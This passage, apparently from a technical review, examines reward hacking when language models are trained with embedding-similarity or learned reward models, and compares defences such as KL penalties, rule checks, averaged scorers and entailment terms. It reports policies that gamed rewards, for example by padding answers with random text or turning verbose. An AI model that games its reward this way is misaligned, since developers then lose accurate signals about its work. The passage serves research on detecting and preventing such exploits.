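- *Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses* (2025) rewarded correct mathematics answers and variety. The policy gave the right answer and then added random text to seem varied. When the researchers multiplied the variety reward by the cosine similarity between the prompt and the response, the policy added text that was superficially related to the prompt.

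The last case is direct evidence that a policy can exploit an embedding score during training, although that score compared the response with the prompt rather than with a reference.

#### The right topic with the wrong claim

Fixed tests such as the August 2026 audit show that encoders give high scores to answers that contradict the reference. A policy trained on an encoder reward could therefore learn to write more such answers, but none of the training studies discussed here shows this happening.

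Unlike padding, contradicting the reference gains a policy nothing, since the same sentence with the right claim would usually score slightly higher. But that difference may be too small to teach accuracy. If the right dose scores 0.98 and the wrong one 0.96, differences in style between answers can easily affect the score more than accuracy does. The policy would then learn to imitate the reference's style without learning to get the facts right.

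### Learned reward models have similar weaknesses

Ordinary reward models have these problems too. In *HARVE*, Liu, Bo and colleagues (2026) built 1,203 pairs, each with a good answer and a flawed one. For the professional questions, such as those about law, two lawyers prepared good answers and GPT-5-mini rewrote each one with a single flaw, keeping the length and structure. Eight open reward models preferred the good answer in 67.5% to 84.1% of the test pairs, where guessing would give 50%. Removing necessary caveats was one of the changes that most often led models to prefer the flawed answer, and one model preferred the good answer in only 21.4% of these pairs.

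These figures don't show whether reward models are better or worse than encoders, because Liu and colleagues chose flaws likely to fool reward models and didn't test encoders. A fair comparison would need a third text as the reference, because an encoder that compared the good answer with itself would give it a similarity of 1 and pick it every time.

They also propose a repair that needs no retraining. A reward model's last layer computes the score as the dot product of a weight vector w and the answer's hidden state h. For each kind of flaw, they average the difference between the hidden states of the flawed and good answers, using only pairs where the model scored the flawed answer higher. They then remove the part of w that lies along these average differences.

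Suppose the reward model's weight vector w is (3, 2), the good answer's hidden state is (1, 3) and the flawed answer's is (3, 2). Taking dot products with w, the good answer scores 9 and the flawed answer scores 13. If the average difference for this flaw points along the first dimension, subtracting that part of w leaves (0, 2), and the good answer scores higher, 6 to 4. In practice, the method subtracts between 1.1 and 2.5 times that part of w, depending on the reward model.

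The edit raised the rate of correct choices by an average of 21.1 percentage points on the kinds of flaw it targeted. It also raised scores on a separate benchmark by 2.4 points. But these were fixed tests, and training a policy against the edited model might expose other flaws.

Giving a reward model a reference answer may delay reward hacking a little. In *Echo-N1* (2025), a policy trained for empathetic conversation began hacking its reward after about 3,000 samples. When the reward was instead the probability that the policy's answer beat a reference, hacking began after about 4,000. This is a single comparison, and the reference did not prevent hacking.

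### Comparing the guards

| Guard | What it can block | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| KL penalty | Answers that the starting model almost never writes | Holds back rare good answers too |
| Early stopping | Exploits that appear late in training | Needs regular checks by people or an independent judge |
| Rule checks | Faults that a program can detect | Rejects some legitimate answers |
| Several encoders | Errors that the encoders don't share | More computation for every answer |
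| Composite reward | Faults that one of the other parts detects | More weights to set and more scores to exploit |

#### Limiting how far training goes

In the example at the start of this section, raising β from 0.02 to 0.05 would hold the bad answer's share to about 2% instead of 64%. A KL penalty is much less effective against an exploit that is already common. If 20% of the starting model's answers were vague and had the same lead of 0.15, their share would still rise to 83% with β at 0.05.

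Early stopping can catch common exploits if the developer doesn't use the reward to choose when to stop. Zogaj and colleagues tracked grammar, naturalness and repeated word pairs, and chose a checkpoint from well before the collapse. They measured naturalness with Llama-3.1-8B, the same model they had started training from. It rated the final rewrites more natural than the original texts (87.2 against 82.0), but their human evaluation found a moderate drop.

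A judge also needs instructions on what to look for. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gave its judge a reference response and asked it to flag generic answers, needless refusals and stock phrases. The instructions included a caution that not every refusal is reward hacking.

Another option is to let the policy exploit the reward and then repair the policy. The Chinese-to-Thai study fine-tuned its verbose policy for one more pass on 10,000 headlines with Thai translations. A language-model judge preferred the repaired policy to the model from before reinforcement learning in 72.3% of comparisons. Some of this gain may come from the extra fine-tuning.

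#### Rule checks

A rule is most effective when it multiplies the reward. If it adds points instead, as in the Tibetan study, a high enough similarity can make up for breaking the rule. For this reason, *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026) multiplies the whole reward by a score for language and script. An answer mostly in Latin script gets 0, and one that reasons in written Chinese instead of Cantonese keeps only a tenth of its reward, even if it is correct.

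Rules can be too strict. The Thai study gave no reward to any output containing a Chinese character, so a good headline that quoted a Chinese name in the original script would also get none. Rules also block only what their authors thought of. SCPO's rule stops an agent from earning credit repeatedly for the same step, but not from earning it for a useless step that resembles a new one.

*Reward Hacking Mitigation using Verifiable Composite Rewards* (2025) used embedding similarity as a check when training a model on medical exam questions. It penalised reasoning whose embedding was close to phrases that give away the answer too early. Training then pushes the policy to lower the similarity, which it could also do by giving the answer away early in unusual words.

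#### Several scorers

Using several encoders helps only if they make different mistakes. Chen and colleagues list "lucrarea" as a sticky token for sentence-t5-base, gtr-t5-base and instructor-base, which all build on Google's T5 model. Averaging the scores from these three would leave the exploit in place.

Zogaj and colleagues provide indirect evidence that averaging rewards can help. They trained two policies to make text harder to translate, each against a different translation system, and a third against the average of both systems. The third policy lowered average translation quality to 0.48, compared with 0.52 for each of the others. Another policy, trained on a different difficulty score, did best on that score, but its rewrites were slightly easier to translate than the originals (0.66 against 0.63). These rewards measured difficulty, so it is unknown how much averaging would help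 with similarity rewards.

Developers can also keep retraining the scorer on the policy's latest outputs. Wang and colleagues trained a model to predict their critique reward, and its accuracy fell during reinforcement learning unless they kept updating it. Updating improved average benchmark results by less than 1 point, and updating too fast made the results worse. An encoder could be retrained this way, with the policy's exploits as hard negatives, but none of these studies tried it.

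#### Balancing a composite reward

Ichihara and colleagues worked out how strongly the most variable part of a composite reward dominates the others. If the parts are uncorrelated and the group is large, the correlation between part i and the GRPO advantage is

σᵢ / σ

where σᵢ is the standard deviation of that part and σ that of the total. If similarity has a standard deviation of 0.03 and readability 0.15, the total has 0.153. The correlations are then 0.20 for similarity and 0.98 for readability, so the policy learns almost entirely from readability.

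The remedy is to standardise each part of the reward separately within each group, rather than over the whole batch as in the method described earlier. With ordinary GRPO, the Llama model's readability rose from 0.67 to 0.90, but BLEURT fell from 0.65 to 0.60, and a language-model judge preferred its translations to the untrained model's 35.6% of the time. With the remedy, readability was 0.69, BLEURT was 0.66, and the judge preferred the trained model's translations 68.8% of the time. However, a part whose differences are mostly noise gets as much influence as the others.

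### Combining similarity, entailment and entities

Adding an entailment model is the most direct defence against wrong claims. Yan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforced Curriculum Pre-Alignment for Domain-Adaptive VLMs*, did this for a model that answers questions about images. They compare an answer with the reference in three ways: S_s is the cosine similarity from Sentence-BERT, S_f comes from an entailment model that checks both directions, and S_e is the F1 score for the named entities that the two texts share. The combined score is

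S = α S_s + (1 − α)[β S_f + (1 − β) S_e]

With their settings of α = 0.6 and β = 0.7, this becomes

S = 0.6 S_s + 0.28 S_f + 0.12 S_e

The reward is 1 if S is above a threshold and −1 otherwise. The threshold starts at 0.7 and rises to 0.8.

Suppose the reference is "The X-ray shows a fracture of the left clavicle". The scores in the table are invented, and S_f is assumed to be 0 for a contradiction and 1 for entailment in both directions.

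| Answer | S_s | S_f | S_e | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The X-ray shows no fracture of the left clavicle" | 0.97 | 0 | 1 | 0.702 |
| The same answer, with an unsure entailment model | 0.97 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.814 |
| "The left collarbone is broken" | 0.80 | 1 | 0 | 0.760 |

The negated answer would pass at either threshold on similarity alone. With the entailment term, it just passes at 0.7 and fails at 0.8. A detected contradiction can score at most 0.6 + 0.12 = 0.72, so any threshold of 0.72 or higher blocks it.

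As the second row shows, the answer can still pass. Any S_f above 0.35 brings its score to at least 0.8, so the reward depends on the entailment model being confident as well as right. The correct answer in the third row fails at 0.8 because it says "collarbone" instead of "clavicle", which lowers its similarity and, in this example, its entity score. Letting the entailment model veto answers would block the contradictions it detects at any threshold, but would also reject every correct answer it misclassified as a contradiction.

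The loophole for detected contradictions also depends on the threshold schedule. Under Yan and colleagues' formula, the threshold rises above 0.72 after 1.25% of training, so the loophole closes quickly. However, one passage in the paper swaps the starting and final thresholds. If the training code also swapped them, the threshold would fall from 0.8 to 0.7, and contradictions could pass during the last 95% of training.

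The ablation removes the two parts of the training schedule but doesn't test the reward's three parts. One part of the schedule gives the policy the beginning of the reference answer and gradually shortens the portion given. The schedule seems to matter far more than the reward. On image captions, the untrained model had a BLEU-1 score (the share of single words that match a reference) of 0.446. The composite reward without the schedule gave 0.444, and the full method gave 0.748. Each training step took 56% longer than with ordinary GRPO.

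Yan and colleagues varied α and β from 0 to 1, but they chose the values using BLEU-1 and three other measures of agreement with the reference captions or reports. Adding the word "no" to an answer barely changes its BLEU-1 score, so BLEU-1 is a poor way to choose the weight of a term meant to catch contradictions. A better test would be to train one policy with the entailment term and one without, then count how many of each policy's answers contradict the reference.
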